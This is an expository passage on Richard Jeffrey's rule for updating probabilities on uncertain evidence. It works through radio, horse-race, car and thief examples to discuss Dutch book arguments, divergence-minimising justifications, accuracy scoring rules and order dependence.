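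### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi objected to letting probabilities change when the person accepts no statement as evidence. He and Jeffrey debated the point at a symposium in 1968, and Swain (1970) summarises both positions in *Induction, Acceptance, and Rational Belief*. Levi held that rational probabilities must be grounded in experience to be more than subjective, and that this requires accepting some statements as evidence. Jeffrey had proposed that experience could ground them without this. On Levi's view, the radio listener would have to accept a statement that explains why the probability that the voice is Olivier's should be 0.8 and not, say, 0.6.

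Jeffrey replied that the theory is a practical framework for deliberation that ends in action. In it, "degree of belief" is a technical term for an attitude to risks and has little to do with accepting statements. Jeffrey also rejected the criticism that the theory makes all coherent sets of probabilities equally good. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey adds that people are not irrational if they can't describe the features of a voice, and may still have had good reason to be pretty sure whose it was.

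Diaconis and Zabell consider Levi "thoroughly rebutted". Jeffrey has a good answer to the demand for a sentence describing the sound, because people recognise voices reliably without one. But part of Levi's worry survives, because Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.8 as given and applies equally to the listener with the strange belief about rain. One could defend the 0.8 by showing that the listener is right about four times in five when this sure of a voice. Such a track record would ground the number in experience without a description of the sound, but anyone relying on it would have to accept it as evidence.

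### Betting against someone who breaks the rule

Coherence at a single moment doesn't require anyone to keep their conditional probabilities fixed. Two philosophers looked for a betting argument for keeping them fixed, and both built on David Lewis's argument about ordinary conditioning. In Lewis's argument, a bettor who knows how a person will revise their probabilities can make a sure profit unless the person conditions.

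Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) extended this to uncertain evidence. In the radio example, suppose the listener has a fixed policy of lowering the probability of "old" given Olivier from 0.6 before a broadcast to 0.5 after it, whatever the voice sounded like. A bookmaker who knows the policy offers a bet that pays $100 if the reader is Olivier and the recording is old, pays nothing if he is Olivier and it is recent, and refunds the stake if he is Gielgud. The listener thinks $60 is a fair price before the broadcast and $50 afterwards, so the bookmaker sells the bet for $60 and buys it back for $50. Before the broadcast, the bookmaker also sells a side bet that pays $5 if the reader is Olivier. At even odds, its fair price is $2.50.

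| Bookmaker's gain from | Olivier | Gielgud |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the main bet at $60 and buying it back at $50 | $10 | $0 |
| Selling the side bet | −$2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | $7.50 | $2.50 |

The listener loses money whoever is reading aloud, even though each price seemed fair to the listener when they agreed to it. The result is the same whatever new probability the listener gives to Olivier.

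A policy can also raise the conditional probability on some occasions and lower it on others, depending on how sure the listener becomes that the reader is Olivier. The bookmaker then bets only when the conditional probability will fall. For this to work, Armendt needs an independence condition. Given that the reader is Olivier, learning how sure the listener will end up must not change the listener's probability that the recording is old. Armendt thinks that similar conditions are plausible for most events. For instance, given that a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, however much the first nine tosses make someone doubt that it is fair.

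The condition may not hold in the radio example. If old recordings make voices harder to recognise, then being left unsure whether the voice is Olivier's is itself evidence that the recording is old. Armendt acknowledges such exceptions, and shows only that people who break Jeffrey's rule for events that meet the condition expose themselves to a sure loss.

Armendt also considers a policy that depends on something besides the new probabilities on the partition, and asks what that could plausibly be. Crackle is one answer. With the percentages above, crackle raises the probability of "old" given Olivier from 0.6 to 0.9, and its absence lowers it to 0.4. A listener who follows this policy breaks Jeffrey's rule on the partition "Olivier or Gielgud" every time. But the bookmaker can't exploit the policy by selling the bet at $60 only for the occasions without crackle, because the listener already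 values such a bet at only $40.

The argument also assumes that the listener has a policy, that the bookmaker knows it, and that both know in advance which partition the evidence will affect. Armendt points out that putting every event into the partition wouldn't avoid this last assumption, because there would then be no other probabilities for Jeffrey's rule to update.

Skyrms objects that arguments like Armendt's, which use probabilities about one's own future probabilities, solve a slightly different problem from Jeffrey's. They can treat "my probability for Olivier is now 0.8" as something the listener learns for certain, whereas Jeffrey supposed that the listener learns no proposition for certain. In 1987, Skyrms gave an argument that avoids this by adding a later observation that removes the doubt. A bookmaker posts odds on the colour and flavour of a jellybean, posts new odds after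 seeing it in dim light, and posts odds again when someone announces the true colour. In this version, the bookmaker's consistency is at stake.

Skyrms requires the final odds to depend only on the original odds and the announced colour, not on what happened in the dim light, so the bookmaker treats the glimpse as evidence about colour alone. If the announced colour is red, the final probability of cherry flavour must equal the original probability of cherry given red. To avoid a sure loss on bets made in the dim light, the bookmaker's probability of cherry given red at that stage must also equal the final probability of cherry. The original and dim-light conditional probabilities are therefore equal, which is the J-condition.

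Skyrms also reports a converse, that in this setting a bookmaker who is prepared to move to any non-zero probabilities for the colours, and always uses Jeffrey's rule, is coherent. The betting argument therefore doesn't settle how far a glimpse should move anyone. If the bookmaker also has probabilities for the opinions that the glimpse might produce, coherence requires the original opinion to be the average of those opinions, weighted by their probabilities, as in Huttegger's result on larger spaces. For example, a radio listener who expects to end up at either 0.8 or 0.2 for Olivier, with equal chances, must start at 0.5 to be coherent.

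In a radio version of Skyrms's argument, an announcer says after the broadcast who was reading. On hearing that it was Olivier, the listener who noticed crackle would give "old" a probability of 0.9, while the original opinion gave 0.6. The final opinion therefore depends on more than the original opinion and the announcement. This violates Skyrms's requirement, so the argument gives the listener no reason to prefer 0.54 to 0.86.

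## A horse race: where every common distance gives Jeffrey's rule

The radio listener had to work out which beliefs the broadcast had affected. In an older puzzle, the wording seems to make this clear, leaving only arithmetic. Three horses, A, B and C, have chances of 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11 of winning a race. Then circumstances come to light that raise A's chance to 1/2. What are the chances of B and C now?

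Diaconis and Zabell take the puzzle from the 1901 edition of *Choice and Chance*, a textbook by the English mathematician and clergyman William Whitworth. According to Swetz, Whitworth compiled the book from lectures to young ladies at Queen's College, Liverpool, in 1866.

Whitworth reasons that A loses if either B or C wins. The chance that A loses has fallen from 9/11 to 1/2, a ratio of 18 to 11, so Whitworth reduces B's and C's chances of winning in the same ratio. B's chance becomes 4/11 × 11/18 = 2/9, and C's becomes 5/11 × 11/18 = 5/18.

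This is Jeffrey's rule on the partition "A wins" and "A loses", more than fifty years before Jeffrey's thesis. Whitworth shrinks the chances of B and C by the same factor, which assumes the J-condition, here that the news leaves B and C in their old ratio of 4 to 5. That is reasonable if the news is that A has just run a fast training gallop, but wrong if the news is heavy rain, which suits A but also suits B better than C.

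A mechanical updater only has to find the distribution closest to the old one among those that give A a probability of 1/2, without considering gallops or rain.

### Splitting the divergence in two

Diaconis and Zabell's Theorem 5.1 states that Jeffrey's rule gives a closest distribution by three common measures: the variation distance, the Hellinger distance and the I-divergence. The proof for the I-divergence uses little more than the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

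Let Q be any candidate, so that Q(Ei) = P*(Ei) for each member of the partition. For an outcome x inside Ei, Q(x) equals P*(Ei) × Q(x | Ei), and P(x) equals P(Ei) × P(x | Ei). Therefore

log(Q(x)/P(x)) = log(P*(Ei)/P(Ei)) + log(Q(x | Ei)/P(x | Ei)).

Averaging both sides, with the probabilities Q(x) as weights, gives

I(Q,P) = [sum over i of P*(Ei) log(P*(Ei)/P(Ei))] + [sum over i of P*(Ei) × Di],

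where Di is the I-divergence of the candidate's probabilities given Ei from the old probabilities given Ei.

The left-hand bracket is the divergence on the partition alone, which is the same for every candidate because the news fixes the values P*(Ei). The right-hand bracket is the average divergence within the members. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the candidate keeps the old conditional probabilities inside every member that still has a positive probability. That requirement is the J-condition, so Jeffrey's rule gives the unique closest candidate.

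In the horse race, the divergence on the partition is 0.260, using natural logarithms. Whitworth's answer adds no further divergence. A candidate that gives B 0.4 and C 0.1 adds 0.133, because it changes the relative chances of B and C, a change the news did not require.

The inverse divergence, I(P,Q), splits in the same way, but with the old probabilities P(Ei) as the weights. It is also smallest when the conditional probabilities stay the same, so minimizing either divergence gives the same result when the news is about a single partition.

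### One inequality for a whole family

The f-divergences have the form

sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × f(Q(x)/P(x)),

where f is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. Taking f(u) = u log u gives the I-divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives its inverse. For the Hellinger distance, f(u) is the square of √u − 1, and for the variation distance it is half the absolute value of u − 1.

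By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Inside Ei, the average of the ratios Q(x)/P(x), weighted by the old probabilities given Ei, is P*(Ei)/P(Ei) for every candidate Q. So Ei contributes at least P(Ei) × f(P*(Ei)/P(Ei)) to the divergence. A candidate achieves this minimum if all its ratios inside Ei are equal, as they are under Jeffrey's rule.

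In the race, the ratios for B and C must average 11/18, with weights of 4/9 and 5/9. Whitworth's answer sets both ratios to 11/18. The candidate that gives B 0.4 and C 0.1 has ratios of 1.1 and 0.22. These have the same weighted average, but because they are unequal, the inequality implies a larger distance.

Diaconis and Zabell's Theorem 6.1 states the result for every f-divergence, using earlier work by Csiszár. It also covers quantities that vary continuously, such as the winner's time. If the graph of f has no straight stretches, Jeffrey's rule gives the only closest distribution.

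The graph for the variation distance consists of two straight lines that meet at u = 1, so ties are possible. In the race, the variation distance is the total probability that moves from one horse to another. A gains 7/22, which is therefore the smallest possible distance, and every candidate in which neither B nor C gains has that distance. B's new chance can be anything from 1/22 to 4/11 in these tied candidates. For example, one of them leaves B at 4/11 and takes A's whole gain from C. Jeffrey's answer is also one of them, so the variation distance does not single it out.

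### Squared differences

Euclidean distance is not an f-divergence. Minimizing it minimizes the sum of the squared differences, (Q(x) − P(x))², so B and C lose the same amount, not the same proportion. Together they have to lose 7/22, so each loses 7/44, which leaves B with 9/44 and C with 13/44.

| Measure of closeness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Old probabilities) | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.455 |
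| I-divergence in either direction, Hellinger distance | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Variation distance | 0.5 | 0.045 to 0.364 | the rest |
| Squared differences | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.295 |

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive the squared-difference rule from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. In a companion paper, they argue that only quadratic measures of this type keep people out of certain dilemmas.

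A person doesn't know which outcome will happen, so they can compare candidates only by expected inaccuracy. Leitgeb and Pettigrew calculate it with the old probabilities. If x happens, the inaccuracy of Q is 1 − 2Q(x) plus the sum of all the squares of Q. Averaging over x and rearranging gives

expected inaccuracy of Q = [sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²] + [1 − sum of P(x)²].

The right-hand bracket does not involve Q, so the candidate with the smallest expected inaccuracy is also the closest by squared differences. Leitgeb and Pettigrew remark that Diaconis and Zabell did not consider this measure, and that Jeffrey's rule does not minimise it.

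The squared-difference rule is only slightly better than Jeffrey's rule in expected accuracy. In the race, it scores 0.7800 and Jeffrey's rule 0.7806, where lower is better. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's example concerns a stranger in the distance who is one of three people. They give the scores as 39/50, or 0.780, for Jeffrey's rule and 35/54, or 0.648, for theirs. The second figure is a mistake, because the sum they set out comes to 7/9, or 0.778. Their rule still scores better, but by only about 0.002.

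The rule also gives strange results when the news is strong. If A's probability rises to 0.95, subtracting equal amounts would make B's probability negative, so the rule sets B to zero and gives C the remaining 0.05, even though nobody has heard anything against B in particular. Under Jeffrey's rule, B keeps 0.022 and C keeps 0.028. The rule does allow B's probability to rise from zero later, which Jeffrey's rule does not, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew count this as a virtue.

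The squared-difference rule also doesn't reduce to ordinary conditioning when the news is certain. Suppose C's probability drops to zero. Conditioning gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. The squared-difference rule splits C's 5/11 equally between the other two, which gives A 9/22 and B 13/22. Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend this by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Evidence that rules out a victory for C removes that outcome from the calculation of expected inaccuracy, and conditioning follows, whereas evidence that only sets its probability to zero leaves the outcome in the calculation.

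The answer also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the racecard lists "C wins by a nose" and "C wins by more" as separate outcomes, with probability 5/22 each. The rule now subtracts 7/66 from B and from each of the two C outcomes. B ends with 17/66 and C with 16/66, so B is now more probable than C, although splitting C's win in two adds no information about the horses. An f-divergence gives the same answer with either list, because it compares ratios. Leitgeb and Pettigrew take the list of possible worlds as given, so their argument does not settle which list a person should use.

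### The red car and the ghosts

Two years later, Levinstein argued in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* that the squared-difference rule is irrational and that the Brier score must be rejected too. In Levinstein's main example, someone is about 95 per cent sure that the car behind a door is blue, and thinks it is red if it is not blue. The person also gives the existence of ghosts a probability of about 0.0005, and sees no connection between ghosts and the car's colour. The door opens in fairly good light, and the person becomes 99 per cent sure that the car is red.

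Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of ghosts at 0.0005, but the squared-difference rule raises it to 0.47. The squared-difference rule adds about 0.47 to both "red, and there are ghosts" and "red, and there are no ghosts", although the second was about 2,000 times more probable to begin with. Under this rule, a person who is 99 per cent sure that the car was red puts the probability of ghosts at 0.47, while a person who becomes certain of it, and conditions, still puts it at 0.0005.

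In Levinstein's other example, someone thinks the president has a 0.43 chance of re-election, but only 0.25 if unemployment rises. Their probability that unemployment will rise then goes from 0.2 to 0.98. Jeffrey's rule lowers the chance of re-election to about 0.25, but the squared-difference rule raises it to 0.44.

One repair is to add the J-condition to the constraints. Jeffrey's rule then follows immediately, with nothing left to minimise. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that a person may do this. In their view, the two rules solve the same problem of getting as close to the truth as possible, but under different constraints. Their theory does not show that either set of constraints is more rational. They also agree with Bradley that the J-condition sometimes should not hold.

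Levinstein calls the repair ad hoc. Someone whose aim is accuracy has no reason to keep the old conditional probabilities if keeping them lowers their expected accuracy. This is a good objection to a theorist who wants to derive everything from accuracy. It is weaker against introspective updating, because a person who looks at a car and judges that its colour has no bearing on ghosts rejects 0.47 because it contradicts their opinion, not to repair a formula.

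Levinstein would keep the accuracy principle but use the logarithmic score, which measures the inaccuracy of Q, when x happens, as −log Q(x). Its expected value under the old probabilities is I(P,Q) plus a term that does not involve Q, so minimising it gives Jeffrey's rule by the argument above. Levinstein also rejects the compromise of using the Brier score only for opinions held at a single time. Imagine that Alice holds the original opinions about the car and the ghosts, Leopold holds those produced by the squared-difference rule, and Jeff holds those produced by Jeffrey's rule. By the Brier score, Alice must expect Leopold to be more accurate than Jeff, but if she updates by Jeffrey's rule on seeing the car, she will adopt Jeff's opinions.

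The dispute over how to score accuracy extends beyond this rule. According to *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021), some measures in the literature can be used to prove that beliefs should be updated by conditioning, and others to prove that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, but none can be used to prove both.

### What the agreement justifies

Williams gave the closeness theorems their most ambitious reading in 1980. He argued that people should adopt the opinions that add the least information to their old ones while respecting the new evidence, and that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are both cases of this principle. The split formula shows why conditioning is one. If the constraint is P*(E) = 1, the divergence on the partition is fixed at −log P(E), and the divergence within E is zero only if every probability given E stays the same. So the closest distribution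 is the old one conditioned on E.

This gives the same reason for both rules and also applies to constraints that neither rule can handle. Diaconis and Zabell call Jeffrey's rule an uncontroversial form of mechanical updating, since virtually every minimum-distance method gives the same result.

But the minimisation imposes the J-condition whether or not the person believes it holds. Suppose the news is that C is lame and will not run. Conditioning raises A's chance to 1/3 and B's to 2/3. Someone who records only that A's chance is now 1/3, and minimises any f-divergence, gets 8/27 for B and 10/27 for C, which gives C about a 37 per cent chance of winning a race it will not run.

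A defender of Williams can reply that the constraint should have included C's lameness, and the formula gives the right answer when it is included. But, as with the detective's smudged confession, a person can notice that something is missing from the constraint only by consulting their own opinions.

The number of measures that yield Jeffrey's rule adds little support for it. They all start from the same constraint, so comparing them can't reveal that the constraint is incomplete. Their results aren't independent either, because Jensen's inequality gives the result for the whole family at once, and a reasonable-looking measure outside the family gives a different one. The philosopher Carl Wagner also pointed out to Leitgeb and Pettigrew that Jeffrey never proposed the rule without the J-condition. Their accuracy argument is therefore an argument against using the formula without that condition,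 as the mechanical updater does.

### Two axioms in place of a distance

Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, object that arguments from distance need different distances for different rules, and that the merits of each distance are themselves in dispute. They derive Jeffrey's rule without any distance. They represent a piece of news by the set of all probability distributions compatible with it, and they impose two axioms:

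- Responsiveness: the new distribution belongs to that set.
- Conservativeness: if the news is silent on the probability of one event given another, that conditional probability stays the same.

In the race, the news is the set of all distributions that give A a probability of 1/2. It does not specify how the other half divides between B and C, so B keeps its probability of 4/9 given that A loses, which yields Whitworth's answer. The squared-difference rule is responsive, but it is not conservative because it lowers that 4/9 to 9/22.

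Silence is hard to define. A definition is too broad if it counts news as silent on a conditional probability whenever the news allows that probability to take any value. Dietrich and colleagues use the example of whether Richard has gone out and whether he is wearing a jacket. Suppose he is out with probability 0.5, and wears a jacket with probability 0.8 if he is out and 0.2 if he is not, which makes 0.5 overall. The news is that he is out with probability 0.9. Each of the three jacket probabilities, taken singly, could still have any value, but they can't all stay the same, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.74, not 0.5. Dietrich and colleagues prove that under this definition no rule covering all of Jeffrey's cases can satisfy both axioms.

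They therefore use a stricter definition, under which the news is silent on the probability of one event given another only if that probability could take any value even with the rest of the person's opinions fixed. The overall jacket probability fails this test. Once we fix how likely Richard is to be out if he is wearing a jacket and if he is not, only one jacket probability makes the probability that he is out 0.9. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 pass, so they stay the same, and the overall jacket probability moves to 0.74. Under this definition, Jeffrey's rule is the only rule that satisfies both axioms when the news gives probabilities on a partition, and conditioning is the only one when the news is that an event has occurred.

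The same axioms also single out a rule for learning new conditional probabilities, previously justified by minimising the inverse I-divergence, so they give a more unified account than the distance arguments do. The news must still be stated completely. Someone who hears that C is lame but enters only "A's chance is 1/3" has entered too large a set of distributions, and conservativeness then preserves the ratio between B and C even though the news changed it.

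### Closeness to the data

So far, closeness has meant how near a person's new opinions are to their old ones, but Jeffrey's rule also has a property that concerns how well a model's predictions fit what people observe. Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, illustrates it with a teacher whose mood is pessimistic, neutral or optimistic, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Each mood has its own forecast of pupils' test marks, from 1 to 10. The teacher's overall prediction is the average of the three forecasts, weighted by the mood probabilities.

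The class does badly, with 10% of pupils getting 1, 30% getting 2, 30% getting 3, 20% getting 4 and 10% getting 5. The teacher works out the probability of each mood given each mark, then averages these probabilities over the marks, weighting each mark by the share of pupils who got it. This is Jeffrey's rule with the marks as the partition. The moods now have probabilities of about 0.249, 0.503 and 0.249, and the I-divergence of the actual marks from the prediction falls from 1.336 to 1.087.

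Jacobs proves that a Jeffrey update never increases this divergence. In the horse race the result is trivial, because the winner determines whether A has won, and so the updated distribution gives "A wins" exactly the required probability of 1/2. The teacher's prediction doesn't match the marks exactly, because the update changes the probabilities of the moods but not the three forecasts, and no mixture of those forecasts fits such poor results.

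Jacobs's proof relies on heavy linear algebra. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a shorter one, in which they recognise the update as a step of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method for estimating quantities that nobody observes directly. They first show that the divergence falls by exactly as much as the average log-probability of the observed marks rises. They then write that rise as the sum of two parts:

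- One part is an average of divergences between the old and the new mood probabilities given each mark, so it can't be negative.
- The other part depends on the new mood probabilities in such a way that Jeffrey's rule makes it as large as possible. At that point it equals the I-divergence of the new mood probabilities from the old ones, which can't be negative either.

The prediction error therefore falls by at least as much as the teacher's opinions move, when I-divergence measures both. In the example, the opinions move by 0.144 and the error falls by 0.249.

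The theorem guarantees that the update improves the fit, but not that it gives the best fit. Complete pessimism would lower the divergence to 0.737, and repeating the update on the same marks would move the teacher towards it. Pinzón and Palamidessi repeat the update to estimate an unknown distribution. A person revising their beliefs could not justify repeating it, because that would count the same test results more than once.

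The guarantee also depends on the distance measure, even though the evidence concerns a single partition. Jacobs gives an example with three possible observations in which a Jeffrey update increases the variation distance between the data and the prediction.

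## Two clues about a thief: when the order of evidence matters

In the horse race, one partition was enough to record the one piece of news. Evidence in a trial arrives piece by piece, so a juror may have to use Jeffrey's rule more than once. If the juror learns each piece for certain, the order of conditioning doesn't affect the final opinion. But when the evidence is uncertain, the order can matter, and some philosophers have considered this a defect in Jeffrey's rule.

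Diaconis and Zabell work through a case in which the order makes no difference. A juror must decide which of four defendants, a, b, c and d, is a thief, and at first thinks them equally likely. Some evidence then makes the juror 80 per cent sure that the thief was left-handed, as a and b are. Further evidence makes the juror 70 per cent sure that the thief was a woman, as a and c are. The juror accepts the J-condition both times.

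The handedness clue multiplies the probabilities of a and b by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those of c and d by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The probabilities of the two women still total 0.5, so the sex clue multiplies those of a and c by 1.4 and those of b and d by 0.6. The same four factors apply in the reverse order.

| Defendant | At first | Handedness clue | Then sex clue | Sex clue | Then handedness clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
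| a, left-handed woman | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| b, left-handed man | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| c, right-handed woman | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| d, right-handed man | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

### Unequal suspects

Suppose the juror starts with 0.1 on a, 0.2 on b, 0.4 on c and 0.3 on d. After the handedness clue, the juror gives "left-handed" a probability of 0.5, and after the sex clue, the juror gives "woman" 0.5. The numbers, though not the story, come from a table that Jeffrey published in 1988. *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (Wagner, 2022) corrected the table's arithmetic.

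If the handedness clue comes first, the total probability of the left-handed defendants rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a factor of 5/3, and that of the right-handed ones falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a factor of 5/7. This lowers the women's total from 0.5 to 19/42, or 0.452, because c was the most likely suspect and her probability has fallen. The sex clue then raises the women's total back to 0.5, a factor of 21/19, and lowers the men's to 0.5, a factor of 21/23.

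If the sex clue comes first, it changes nothing, because the probability that the thief is a woman is already 0.5. The handedness clue then has the effect just described, and the juror makes no further update.

| | At first | Handedness, then sex | Sex, then handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, left-handed woman | 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.167 |
| b, left-handed man | 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.333 |
| c, right-handed woman | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.286 |
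| d, right-handed man | 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.214 |
| Left-handed (a or b) | 0.3 | 0.489 | 0.5 |
| Woman (a or c) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.452 |

In each order, the probability set last is 0.5, and the other partition has moved away from the value it was supposed to have.

### When the two orders agree

Diaconis and Zabell call two partitions Jeffrey independent if updating either one to its new probabilities leaves the other's probabilities unchanged. The thief's handedness and sex meet this condition when the defendants are equally likely, because the women's total probability stays at 0.5 after the handedness clue and the left-handers' total stays at 0.5 after the sex clue. They don't meet it with the unequal priors. By Theorem 3.2, the two orders give the same result if and only if the partitions are Jeffrey independent.

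To see why, call the partitions E and F, with new values pi for Ei and qj for Fj. Let P_E be the distribution after an update on E alone, and P_F the distribution after an update on F alone. Updating on E and then on F multiplies the probability of "Ei and Fj" by pi/P(Ei) and then by qj/P_E(Fj). The reverse order multiplies it by qj/P(Fj) and then by pi/P_F(Ei). The new values cancel, so the orders agree exactly when

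P(Ei) × P_E(Fj) = P(Fj) × P_F(Ei) for every i and j.

Summing the displayed equation over all j gives P(Ei) = P_F(Ei), and summing it over all i gives P_E(Fj) = P(Fj). These two equations are Jeffrey independence. Conversely, if both hold, each side of the displayed equation equals P(Ei) × P(Fj).

The cancelling assumes that every combination of Ei and Fj is possible. Without that assumption, the theorem has exceptions. For example, if two clues both concern the thief's handedness and both lead to a probability of 0.8, their order makes no difference, even though each clue changes the probabilities that the other is about.

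By Theorem 3.3, two partitions are Jeffrey independent for all new values if and only if they are independent in the usual sense. Dependent partitions can still be Jeffrey independent for particular values. Suppose the police have 36 equally likely suspects. Of the 12 short ones, 5 are young, 2 middle-aged and 5 old, and the 12 tall ones divide in the same way. Of the 12 of medium height, 2 are young, 8 middle-aged and 2 old. Height and age are dependent, but a clue that raises "short" from 1/3 to 1/2 at the expense of "tall" leaves each age group at 1/3, because short and tall suspects have the same mixture of ages. Similarly, an age clue that favours the young at the expense of the old leaves the height probabilities unchanged, so these two clues can come in either order. A clue that made medium height more likely would change the age probabilities, and the order would then matter.

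Theorem 3.1 approaches the question through the final values. If both orders end with all the probabilities pi on E and all the probabilities qj on F, then they end at the same distribution, which is the I-projection of the prior onto the distributions with those values. Diaconis and Zabell take this from a theorem of Csiszár's and omit the proof, but when all the new values are positive it takes only a few lines. Either order produces a distribution R in which R(x)/P(x) is a factor depending only on which Ei contains x, multiplied by a factor depending only on which Fj does. Let Q be any distribution with the required values. Then

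I(Q,P) = I(Q,R) + [average of log(R/P) under Q].

Since log(R/P) is a sum of one term for each partition, its average depends only on the probabilities of the Ei and the Fj. Q and R share these probabilities, so the average under Q equals the average under R, which is I(R,P). Therefore I(Q,P) = I(Q,R) + I(R,P), and R is closer to P than any other distribution with the same probabilities for the Ei and the Fj. Only one distribution can have that property, so both orders lead to the same one.

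For the four equally likely defendants, the final distribution has a divergence of 0.275 from the prior. Another distribution, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, also makes the thief 80 per cent likely to be left-handed and 70 per cent likely to be a woman, but its divergence is 0.297. So successive Jeffrey updating, which uses no measure of distance, agrees here with the mechanical method.

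### What the juror believes now

Diaconis and Zabell conclude that "noncommutativity is not a real problem" for successive updating. In their simplest example, two clues bear on the same partition. If one witness brings the juror to 0.8 for "left-handed" and a better witness then brings the juror to 0.3, the juror ends at 0.3. In the reverse order, the juror would end at 0.8. We should not expect these results to match, because the juror's final opinion is different in each case.

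When the partitions differ, the argument depends on the juror having only one current opinion, P*. Suppose P* includes definite probabilities for both handedness and sex. An order of updating is acceptable if it ends with both probabilities and the juror accepts the J-condition at each step. If both orders are acceptable, they give the same result by Theorem 3.1. So when the orders disagree, at least one of them does not match the juror's opinion, and the juror has a reason to reject it.

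One order can work while the other fails. Suppose the priors for a, b, c and d are 0.2, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.6, and the juror now gives "left-handed" and "woman" 0.5 each. Starting with handedness gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The women's total is then already 0.5, so the sex clue changes nothing. Starting with sex ends with the women at about 0.60, because their probability is raised twice, first as if the sex clue were separate evidence and again through the handedness clue. Diaconis and Zabell see no reason to give up the order that works just because the reverse order gives a different result.

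With Jeffrey's priors, neither order of updating leaves both probabilities at 0.5. This is a failure only if the juror still holds both values. Sex and handedness are connected in this group of suspects, so a juror who gave "left-handed" 0.5 after the handedness clue may reasonably drop to 0.489 after the sex clue. A juror who still gives each 0.5 needs another method, such as alternating the two updates until the values settle. Alternating leads to the I-projection, with probabilities of about 0.190, 0.310, 0.310 and 0.190.

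The acceptability test is hard to apply for someone who already knows both clues, because they have to check the J-condition for the handedness clue while pretending not to know about the sex clue. Diaconis and Zabell admit this is "a somewhat unorthodox mental exercise". The difficulty resembles the problem of hindsight they warned about in retrospective conditioning.

### Final probabilities or Bayes factors

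Wagner suggests that people who still find order dependence troubling hold two beliefs. The first, which he accepts, is that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same opinion. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that learning the same thing means ending up with the same new probabilities. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already made this objection to Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s. A new probability of 0.5 for "woman" reflects everything the juror knows, including any earlier evidence about it.

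Jeffrey's table illustrates the mistake. When the sex clue comes first, the probability of "woman" stays at 0.5, so the juror has learned nothing. When it comes after the handedness clue, the probability rises from 0.452 to 0.5, so the juror has gained evidence that the thief is a woman. The two columns therefore compare different evidence, not the same evidence in different orders. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* rejects the idea that an experience comes with fixed final probabilities for the same reason, that an event's new probability should depend on its old one.

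In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed measuring what the evidence contributes by the ratio of new odds to old odds, which is the Bayes factor. The handedness clue raises the odds on "left-handed" from 3:7 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 7/3. The sex clue, coming second, raises the odds on "woman" from 19:23 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 23/19, or about 1.21.

To put the sex clue first and keep its strength, the juror should multiply the original even odds by 23/19, which raises the probability of "woman" to 0.548 rather than 0.5. The probabilities of a, b, c and d become 0.110, 0.181, 0.438 and 0.271. The probability that the thief is left-handed is now 0.290, and multiplying the odds by 7/3 raises it to 0.489. The final probabilities are 0.184, 0.304, 0.316 and 0.196, the same as when the handedness clue came first. This works for any prior, because the final probability of each combination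 is proportional to its original probability times one factor for each clue, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) makes this a theorem. If each clue has the same Bayes factors in both orders, the orders agree. The converse also holds if the partitions overlap enough, for instance if every combination of their members is possible. The 2022 paper adds that when each clue leads to the same final probabilities in both orders, as in the thief example, equal Bayes factors are equivalent to Jeffrey independence. With four equally likely defendants, the factor for "woman" is 7/3 and the factor for "left-handed" is 4, whichever clue comes first.

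Jeffrey had hoped to use the ratio of an event's new probability to its old one, which is simpler than a Bayes factor. Wagner shows where this fails. In the table, the sex clue multiplied the women's probability by 21/19 and the men's by 21/23. Applying the same multipliers to the starting probabilities of 0.5 each gives 0.553 and 0.457, which add up to 1.009. The multipliers implicitly assume something about the prior, since a probability above 1/2, for example, can't double. Jeffrey found that rescaling the results to total 1 fixes the problem, but he never discussed this in print. Rescaling changes both multipliers but preserves their ratio, 23/19, which is the Bayes factor.

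### Ten glimpses of the same cloth

Field took the factors to express the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, so that a given stimulus would always contribute the same amount, though the arithmetic doesn't require this. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that a person could then become nearly certain of something by looking at it repeatedly. Suppose the odds that a cloth is blue start at even, and each glimpse of it by candlelight doubles them. The probability is 0.67 after one glimpse, 0.97 after five, and 0.999 after ten. But the tenth look at the same cloth by the same candle gives the person hardly any new information.

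Ordinary conditioning doesn't have this problem, since *Learning with Confidence* (2025) notes that conditioning on the same observation again changes nothing. According to Wagner, Garber's example led philosophers to ignore Field's formula, although the formula doesn't depend on the claim about stimuli. A Bayes factor can describe what a person learned on one occasion, given everything they already knew, and on that reading the factor for the tenth glimpse is close to 1.

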